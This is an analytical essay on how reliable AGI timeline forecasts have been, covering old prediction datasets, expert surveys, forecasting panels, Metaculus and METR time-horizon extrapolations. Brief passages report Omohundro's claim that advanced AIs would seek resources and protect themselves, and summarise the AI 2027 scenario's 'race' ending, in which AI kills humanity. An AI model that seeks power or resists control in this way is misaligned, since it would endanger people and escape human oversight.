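People who doubt that AGI will arrive soon often say that experts have always predicted it about twenty years away. Researchers have twice checked this claim against the same collection of old predictions and found some truth in it, but the collection can't support many of the conclusions people have drawn from it.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

For the Singularity Institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in those dates.

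They expected the forecasts to be poor. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right. Someone predicting when human-level AI will arrive does not find out whether the prediction was right until the AI arrives or the predicted date passes, which may be after the forecaster has retired.

To make the predictions comparable, Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster gave AI a 50% chance of arriving, if there was one, and the median when several experts had answered together. Some phrases required judgement. For example, he could treat a prediction made in 2000 that AI would come "within thirty years" as 2030 or as a range with its midpoint in 2015. The list includes his own 2007 prediction, for the year 2207, which he says in *AI timeline prediction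 data* that he no longer stands by.

The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years. But 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). If people had spread their predictions evenly over the next fifty years, a ten-year band would have held 20%. One popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant, but too far off to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer this range. That seems right, since about two thirds of the predictions fell outside it.

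They also concluded that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, which was more damaging because it suggested that expertise was useless here.

### The misread column

That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. She worked out that Armstrong and Sotala (2012) had used a column about how each person arrived at their prediction. One entry in that column was "expert authority", which seems to have meant an expert's unexplained intuition or a layperson's reliance on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had that label.

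An expert who gave reasons was therefore counted as a non-expert. Ben Goertzel ended up among the non-experts and the journalist Brad Darrach among the experts, while Good, Moravec and Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and explained that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each other about the coding. He added that Grace could find the mistake because he and Armstrong had published their data.

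Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' fields.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, and the people trying to build general AI are among the most optimistic. This doesn't show that they know more, because they are as self-selected as the founders of AGI companies. The groups are also small. Among the predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts counted 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and six people in each remaining group.

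### What survived the re-analysis

AI Impacts had also cleaned the data, as described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and statements that weren't about general AI. It also added a few missing predictions, bringing the total to 65. The median predicted date stayed at 2030, and the mean moved from 2040 to 2046.

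It also recorded the predictions differently, noting the earliest year by which the speaker implied that AI was more likely than not, the latest year by which they implied that it was less likely than not, or both. Somebody who says "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second. The medians were 2037 and 2033, close enough to Armstrong's 2030 to suggest that the picture doesn't depend much on how one interprets vague predictions.

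Forecasters have tended to place AI a similar number of years away, whenever they made their predictions. The correlation between the date of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI was only 0.13, though most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other. The six made before 1980 were more optimistic. All six predicted a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times.

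Those six people may not have been typical of their field. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares them with 63 people who answered a survey by the British AI researcher Donald Michie in the early 1970s. The median forecast in Michie's survey was fifty years, longer than in most surveys since 2005. The figure is rough, because the survey seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty years, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole field once expected AI within a couple of decades.

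AI Impacts did not repeat the original tests on its cleaned data, so it neither confirmed nor refuted the cluster of predictions around twenty years. The cluster remained in Armstrong's regrouped figures for every group except "others".

### Comparing failures with everything else

Armstrong and Sotala compared their full set of AI predictions with 15 that had already failed. The failed predictions had placed AI about as many years ahead as the full set did, so they inferred that recent predictions probably contain the same errors. AI Impacts objected that predictions with short timelines fail first, so failed predictions are never a representative sample of past predictions.

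Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, thirty people predict when AI will arrive. Each time, ten of them say it is 10 years away, ten say 20 and ten say 30.

| Years ahead | Predictions made | Failed by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 10 |

In a hypothetical set of predictions, half of the failures are ten-year predictions, although these make up only a third of the total. If people's habits never change, failed predictions should tend to have shorter timelines than predictions overall. In the real data the timelines looked about the same, which suggests that habits had changed. But with only 15 failures, the comparison is too rough to show whether they had. The similarity between predictions made before and after 2000 is better evidence for what Armstrong and Sotala suspected.

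### The Maes–Garreau law

Another theory is that forecasts reflect the forecasters' hope of being rescued from death. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed that people tend to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive at the latest date when they could still expect to be alive. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

The evidence for the Maes-Garreau law was an anecdote, and nobody kept the data behind it. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Kelly heard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks that Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers. Each person had predicted a date around when they would turn seventy.

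Predictions of human-level AI do not follow the Maes-Garreau law, which says that people predict a technology will arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over sixty years, about 17% would have fallen in that range. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between a person's age and the number of years they expected to wait for AI. If the law held and everyone expected to live to 80, a 30-year-old would predict AI in fifty years and a 70-year-old in ten, so the correlation would be strongly negative.

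The law could still hold for uploading, which would save the forecaster's life more directly. Kelly's own small search for predictions of the singularity supports only the weaker claim that many people expect it in their lifetime. But anyone under about sixty who predicts something in twenty years will probably expect to live to see it, whatever their motives. The tests also can't rule out other kinds of wishful thinking. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

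### Five famous predictions

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh mostly examined five well-known predictions, asking what kind of reasoning supported each one and how reliable it would have looked at the time. They also repeated the mistaken finding about experts, which Grace had not yet corrected.

The 1955 proposal for a summer conference at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers, who included John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. They had good credentials, a detailed plan and a history of turning hard problems into working models. Computers could already do calculations that took skilled people a long time, and nobody yet knew that computers would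 find it much harder to understand an ordinary sentence.

Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field in *Alchemy and AI*, a combative paper for RAND. He had no background in AI and relied on his own judgement, but he correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that ambiguity and context in language would be serious obstacles. He went too far in concluding that nobody could use digital computers to make direct progress towards intelligent machines. Still, a sensible reader in 1965 would have wrongly trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus.

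John Searle's "Chinese room" argument of 1980 holds that a program could answer questions in Chinese perfectly without understanding a word. It makes no forecast, but Armstrong and colleagues extracted some predictions from the intuitions behind it. One was that programs built from labelled symbols, the main approach of the time, would fail, and researchers largely abandoned them. Another was that a machine made of brain-like parts would have a better chance of passing for human than one that only copied what the mind does. In 2014 it was too early to judge this prediction, but language models running on ordinary chips are now evidence against it.

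They also considered Steve Omohundro's claim that advanced AIs would tend to seek resources and protect themselves whatever their goals. They accepted it as a warning about what could happen, but thought that showing it was likely required further assumptions. The fifth case was Kurzweil.

Armstrong and colleagues advise judging a prediction by whether it depends on grind or insight. People can predict fairly well how long something will take if it needs only more work and money, but not when somebody will have a new idea, which is why mathematicians seldom say when a famous problem will be solved. A forecast that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain speed therefore deserves trust only if the forecaster shows that no new ideas are needed. Armstrong and colleagues thought plans to simulate a brain came closest to showing this.

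They also suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model would still have worked. Hanson used the dates of the farming and industrial revolutions to predict the next one. If Europe had had little coal, or the ancient Greeks had started a slow industrial revolution, the same method would have given a different date. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is more robust, because it seems to need little more than a market economy without major catastrophes.

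Otherwise they favour forecasters who make clear, checkable claims, break the problem into parts and have a good record. Experts often do better if they write down a simple model and use its answer instead of their hunch. Readers should judge an outsider's prediction as if somebody else had made it, and nearly everyone should be less certain.

The preference for models comes partly from research in other fields, where people can compare a model with many past outcomes. AGI has never arrived, so nobody can check a forecast of its arrival this way, and Roodman's model shows that an elaborate calculation can produce a confident forecast without good grounds. People can at least criticise a model's assumptions, which is a reason to prefer a model to a hunch but not to believe the date it produces. The Dartmouth prediction met most of these standards and still failed.

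### Marking Kurzweil's predictions

*The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the Kurzweil book that persuaded Legg, contains well over a hundred predictions about life in 2009, which Kurzweil has graded himself twice. In the first count, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reproduces, he rated 89 of 108 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) rated 115 of 147 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

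For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the predictions from Ray Kurzweil's book into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from Reddit and Less Wrong, a discussion site, to rate them. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. They rated statements in random order on a five-point scale from true to false, making 531 ratings in all. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, chose which statements to rate. In 2020 another 34 volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

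| Judge | Year predicted | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partly correct |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

The volunteers couldn't decide about the rest, roughly a tenth of the ratings each time.

The gap comes partly from different scoring rules. Armstrong's instructions, in a companion post also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, allowed two extra years, so a statement counted if it was true by 2011. But it had to be something a reader in 1999 could have understood and benefited from, and Armstrong told volunteers not to give vague wording the benefit of the doubt. Kurzweil judged his own predictions more generously. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and counted music players and cameras as portable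 computers. He had predicted that people would commonly wear computers in clothing and jewellery, and counted iPods clipped to a sleeve. He called some predictions that were still a few years from coming true "essentially correct", because they were meant for decades rather than specific years.

Some of these readings are defensible individually. But the volunteers' rules are a better test of whether the predictions were useful, because someone planning ahead in 1999 could not have known how Kurzweil would explain them in 2010.

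It is harder to say whether 42% is good. Armstrong and colleagues found it impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. However, nobody had asked other well-informed people in 1999 to make the same predictions, so there is nothing to compare it with. The score also depends on how one divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second true, so a failed prediction also produced an easy success.

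Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's model of exponential trends deserved more attention than his personal judgement, because he was poor at assessing his own predictions. His later score reflects worse on both the model and his judgement. One clear miss was his prediction that by 2019 phone calls would include three-dimensional images so lifelike that people could mistake them for someone in the room. Faster chips were not enough to make such calls routine, because someone also had to build comfortable equipment that people wanted to buy. This is a reason to doubt his dates for how people will use technology, but only weak evidence about whether AI will match people by 2029.

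### What a record of misses can show

All of these studies except the scoring of Kurzweil rely on people who chose to publish a date, and who seem unusually optimistic. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the survey medians were about a decade later, though the difference varied a lot. For AI researchers, the median was 2051 in statements and 2062 in a set of interviews, while for AGI researchers the medians were 2033 and 2031.

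Half of the original 95 predictions point to 2030 or later, so they can't yet be scored. Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction of its arrival whose date has passed counts as wrong, however sensible it was. Someone who said each year that it was more than ten years away would have been right for decades, but would be wrong once it was less than ten years away, when the forecast would matter. Some recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress.

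Even a forecaster who keeps saying "twenty years" can be reasonable. Suppose she thinks that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, provided it hasn't arrived already. Her median is always twenty years away. If she had given it in 1960, 1980 and 2000, all three dates would have passed without AI, an outcome she would have given a one-in-eight chance. AI Impacts makes the more general point that some reasonable beliefs about the date of AI look the same after time has passed. But a forecaster whose answer never changes should at least explain why nothing learned in forty years has affected it.

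Past failures are evidence against a new forecast only to the extent that it relies on the same reasoning. Good's guess of 1978 is hardly evidence against extrapolating from measured AI performance, a method he could not have used. Old and new forecasts do share some weaknesses, such as having to choose a threshold for deciding that the predicted AI has arrived.

A history of false alarms does not show that AGI is far off. Suppose the other evidence gives a 30% chance of AGI within twenty years. If experts always predict AGI within twenty years, regardless of the truth, another such prediction is no evidence either way, and the chance stays at 30%. If they make that prediction 90% of the time when AGI is that close and 60% of the time when it isn't, hearing it raises the chance to 39%. It would lower the chance only if experts made it more often when AGI was further away.

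## Surveys, forecasting panels and prediction platforms

The old predictions that Wang and Potter collected came from people who had chosen to publish a date. A survey puts the same question to everyone in a defined group, including people who would never have volunteered a forecast, so it represents the group's beliefs more fairly. But surveying people doesn't make their beliefs better informed, and their answers depend to a surprising degree on how the question is worded.

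### Four surveys of machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Katja Grace, who found the error in Armstrong and Sotala's analysis, leads the project. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her team writes to every researcher it can reach who recently published at certain leading venues. The first two rounds covered two venues, and later rounds have covered six. The team pays people to respond, and its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" to avoid drawing a disproportionate share of replies from people worried about AI.

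The main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to consider whether this is feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts the machines. Some respondents are asked about occupations instead of tasks.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
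|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Over eight years, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years to 18. The largest drop came between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, a period in which ChatGPT was released. AI Impacts also widened the pool from two venues to six in 2023, so the change in respondents may explain part of the drop. AI Impacts published the latest answers in September 2026, when they were already more than 18 months old, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

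Each year in the table is when the average of all respondents' forecasts reaches 50%, rather than a typical respondent's answer. Each respondent gives a few points on a curve of probability against time. AI Impacts fits a smooth distribution to each person's points and then averages the distributions. The individual curves, plotted in *2022 AI expert survey results*, cover almost every combination of date and probability. When views differ this much, a small change in the sample can greatly change the year at which the average reaches 50%. If half of a sample were certain of 2035 and the other half of 2100, the average would stay at 50% for 65 years, and a few extra people on one side would determine which of the two years was reported. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends quoting two points on the curve. It suggests reporting a 20% chance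 by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103, that machines could take over all tasks or occupations.

A response rate of 10% or 15% leaves room for bias, but AI Impacts found little sign of a large one. About 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to reply and tended to expect HLMI sooner, so a balanced sample might give a slightly earlier date. Portfolio reports a bigger gap in the latest round, where staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than they used to. The surveys mostly record the views of people who do not see unreleased models.

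### Tasks or occupations

The forecasts in the last two columns of the table are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than HLMI, but respondents put it 56 years later in the latest survey and 105 years later in 2022.

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent either the question about tasks or the one about occupations, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The two groups should have similar views on average, which means the questions must produce nearly all of the gap. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* gives the two definitions, which are almost word for word the same. However, only the people asked about tasks are told to assume that science continues without major disruption,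 and the people asked about occupations first answer questions about particular jobs. Thinking about a particular job, such as a surgeon's, probably brings to mind obstacles that "every task" does not. Grace and her colleagues say they don't know why the gap is so large.

The form of the answer has a smaller effect on forecasts. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which HLMI has, say, a 50% chance of arriving, and others for the chance that it arrives within a given number of years. People asked for probabilities tend to give answers that imply later dates, even though anyone with a settled view could answer both questions from the same probability curve.

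*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included some of the 2016 respondents. In 2016 they had given HLMI an even chance by 2062, but in 2019 they said 2076. Their combined probability for 2040 fell from 14.6% to 7.9%. The 2019 survey's reworded definition may have contributed to the change. However, new respondents who saw the same wording gave 2060, close to the 2058 calculated for a similar group in 2016, so forecasts across the field as a whole hardly changed.

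Most respondents seem to have only a rough sense of how far off such machines are, which they turn into a number when asked, guided by the question. This isn't surprising, since in 2023 only about one in ten said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than any single date, because AI Impacts keeps its wording almost identical from round to round. Since 2022 the date for tasks has moved 17 years earlier and the date for occupations 66 years earlier, so researchers clearly expect both sooner than they did. However, the surveys are of very little help in deciding whether to plan for 2042 or 2098.

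### Whether an explosion would follow

AI Impacts asks a random subset of respondents to judge the argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that within five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the answers over time.

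| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than people 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than people 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Each of these medians is based on 213 to 386 answers. They barely changed while the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, which makes sense because the questions are about what happens once HLMI exists. The typical respondent thinks the argument is about as likely to be right as wrong, but doesn't expect an explosion within two years of HLMI.

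Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thinks the 10% makes "zero sense", because a machine that does everything better than people, and works in a completely different way, would already be vastly better on the day it arrived. He is right about most tasks. Machines were far ahead of people at arithmetic and chess long before they could write an essay, and a machine that had just caught up on the last and hardest task would be far ahead on nearly all the others. But a respondent may have taken the question to mean vastly better at every profession, including the last one in which the machine caught up. On that reading, 10% is low but not absurd. Either way, the answers are poor evidence about how long takeoff would last, since respondents may have pictured different starting points.

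In its pilot study, METR asked a question that is easier to check: how likely was it that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a tripling of the pace? According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with an outstanding record on other questions. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

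That last figure shows where the forecasters disagree with Chan and colleagues, who cite an extrapolation in which AI carries out months-long research projects by mid-2028. The forecasters in the pilot study could accept that date and still put the chance of a tripling of the pace below one in five. They must expect something other than the skill of the researchers, such as computing power or the time experiments take, to hold progress back.

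### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a standing panel that answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists the panel's experts as top-cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies, and policy specialists. The institute also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who could qualify by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of an earlier forecasting tournament.

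The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel survey about AGI from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as an AI system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system had to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and their median year was 2047.

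People who quote the 2050 usually drop the "if". An 80% chance that it happens at all, and a 50% chance of 2050 or earlier if it does, make an overall chance of only 40% by 2050. To reach an even chance overall, the conditional probability has to be 62.5%, which falls halfway between the expert's 50% and 75% points, in about 2057. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

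The definition sets a high standard for quality, and requiring the panel's agreement probably adds some delay. In other ways it is easier to meet than HLMI, which includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. Even so, the experts' date is later than 2042, the date machine-learning researchers gave for HLMI a year and a half earlier. Economists and policy specialists may expect slower progress than machine-learning researchers do. Specifying the occupations and the percentile may also make people think of obstacles, with the same effect as asking about occupations in the AI Impacts survey.

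Forecasts depend at least as much on who answers as on how AGI is defined. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a gathering of people who work on existential risk gave a median forecast of 2033 for AGI. Experts on the same panel also differ widely. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of FRI's experts put the chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less.

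FRI's experts have been steadier than the AI Impacts respondents who were asked twice. The institute asked in the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Panellists answered on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. However, one point is a large difference on this scale, and nine months is short compared with three years.

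### Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting website open to anyone. People can revise their forecasts at any time, and the site combines them into a running estimate that gives more weight to recent ones. It therefore shows changes of opinion much faster than a survey that takes two years to publish.

Metaculus's two best-known AGI questions each define the milestone by a set of tests. For "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a conversational Turing test, do well on a language-understanding test and the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, and learn to play an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the "first general AI system", it must pass a harder, two-hour Turing test, do well on demanding exams in many subjects and in programming, and use a robot to assemble a detailed model car from its instructions.

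In 2020, the Metaculus estimate for the first general AI system was after the middle of the century. By early 2025, it had fallen to around 2030. In July 2026, it was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. This was a couple of years later than the early 2025 estimate, though AI had kept improving. The July 2026 estimate for weakly general AI was August 2028.

Metaculus's date for general AI is about fifteen years earlier than FRI's. Its tests are easier in one respect, because a system doesn't have to do anyone's job, but a system that could do every office job in the world would still fail if it couldn't assemble a model car. A forecaster might therefore have moved the date because of news about robot hands, without changing their view of when AI will do AI research. Metaculus's participants are also volunteers, and people who forecast AGI in their spare time probably expect it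 sooner than average.

### What AI researchers say about automating their own work

Surveys show what people expect but seldom why. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, four had left one of these companies, and nine were academics, most of them PhD students. The others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

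Most of them described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at coding, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole projects. They disagreed about how hard the last step is. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to it through steady improvement. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen people, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished carrying out research from deciding what research is worth doing, and many expected the second to be harder for AI. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart, and that a model trained on typical examples will learn to produce typical ideas. Two others thought AI would easily generate ideas and that checking them would be the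 bottleneck. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews.

The groups explained their disagreement in ways unflattering to each other. Company researchers said that they had watched progress from the inside and had repeatedly seen confident objections proved false. One academic said that talking about an intelligence explosion could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another said that academics assume you don't know enough if you aren't criticising. Sceptics replied that companies have to impress investors, and some company researchers admitted that strong believers tend to leave academia for the companies. If so, the companies' optimism partly reflects whom they hire, and it would be a mistake to count their staff as independent witnesses. But inside knowledge and selection could both contribute, and interviews can't separate their effects.

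Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This share cannot be generalised to all AI researchers, because most participants had a prior interest in the subject. Field and colleagues found many of them by searching for papers on self-improvement, through workshops on related subjects, or through recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. The counts are also uncertain, so the participants' reasons are more useful than the totals. Field alone devised the categories, the AI model Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts, and nobody measured how well two people would have agreed on the classifications. Field and colleagues also report in one place that 17 of the 25 expected companies to keep research-capable AI increasingly for internal use, and in another that half of the 20 who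 gave a clear answer did.

A year later, some researchers thought that the milestones had already been reached. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said AGI, defined as AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. About 26% said that AI capable of recursive self-improvement already existed, while 35% put it between three and 25 years away. Yet 52% said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must believe both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or think it has happened. The poll was small and there is no sign that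 its respondents were a random sample, so it mostly shows that researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists.

### How accurate the groups have been

Nobody can score a forecast of 2042 yet, but some shorter-term forecasts can already be compared with results. In the same survey as its AGI question, FRI asked for the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, on METR's measure. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by 1.6 of the 1.9 hours that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

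The growth rate implied by the forecast is more informative than the size of its error. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means one doubling about every seven months. That was the long-run rate, but the horizon at 50% reliability had been doubling about every three months since 2024, so the experts had in effect predicted a return to the old rate. They expected an even sharper slowdown for longer tasks. Their median date for an eight-hour task at 80% reliability was 2030, which implies 18 months or more per doubling. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies only a modest slowdown from their own forecast for December.

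An older tournament run by FRI had a similar result. In 2022 its superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had done well on politics and economics, where there are many comparable past cases, but that experience didn't help them much with a technology changing this quickly.

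Experts have also predicted some advances too early, mostly in tasks that involve the physical world. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey in which researchers gave an even chance that a robot would fold laundry as well and as quickly as a shop worker within about six years. No robot could do so by 2022. The same respondents did not expect AI to write a good high-school essay until about 2026, but language models were doing that for millions of pupils by 2023.

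The groups have tended to expect progress in mathematics, writing and code later than it came. AI research mostly needs these skills, so the groups' dates for automated AI research may be too late as well. Their record is a weaker reason to bring forward their dates for AGI or HLMI, which depend on much more than these skills.

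## Scenario models from AI 2027 onward

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected growth in METR's time horizon to slow, but other forecasters have extrapolated that growth to estimate when AI research will be automated. The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has done this most publicly, publishing the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It has since replaced the model behind the scenario and revised its dates, sometimes earlier and sometimes later.

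### How METR measures a time horizon

METR collects software tasks and finds out how long a skilled person needs for each. An AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which P is 50%), and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and s is 1, the model completes four-hour tasks 80% of the time, so its 80% horizon is four hours. The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, and the model usually spends much less time on them.

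The measurements have become less precise as models have improved. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long they would take a person. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at four months per doubling.

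A horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. It estimates that the horizon on tasks picked at random from AI companies' work is a third to a half as long as on METR's. If the horizon doubles every four months, using the easy-to-check tasks instead of METR's would make a forecast date about 17 months earlier, and using the company tasks would make it four to six months later.

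### From a horizon to a date

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will be able to take over coding when its 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. METR's tasks go up to about 16 hours. Getting from 16 to 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings (16 × 2^7 = 2,048), so the wait is seven times the doubling time. In METR's data, the doubling time is 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019. Several forecasters now use about four months.

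| Doubling time | To 500 hours (three months' work) | To 2,000 hours (a year's work) | To 6,000 hours (three years' work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.2 years | 1.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 4 months | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 196 days | 2.7 years | 3.8 years | 4.6 years |

The date depends more on the doubling time than on the required horizon. Making the required horizon twelve times longer adds less than a year at the fastest rate and about two years at the slowest, whereas the choice of doubling time alone can more than double the wait. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% also delays the date. The best 80% horizon that METR had reported by May 2026 was 3.1 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours from there would take more than nine doublings, or about three years at four months each.

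All of these figures assume that the doubling time stays the same. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28. Infinitely many take 40 months, because the series 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ... adds up to 40. People call such growth superexponential. One argument for it is that somebody who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier. Another is that an AI that could do anything a person can, however long it took, would have an infinite horizon, which a constant doubling time would never produce. But these arguments don't establish how quickly the doublings should shorten, and METR's data are too noisy to settle it.

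### The scenario and its first model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The company's AI takes over coding in early 2027, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps going and AI eventually kills humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it pauses to fix its safety problems, and a few people keep control.

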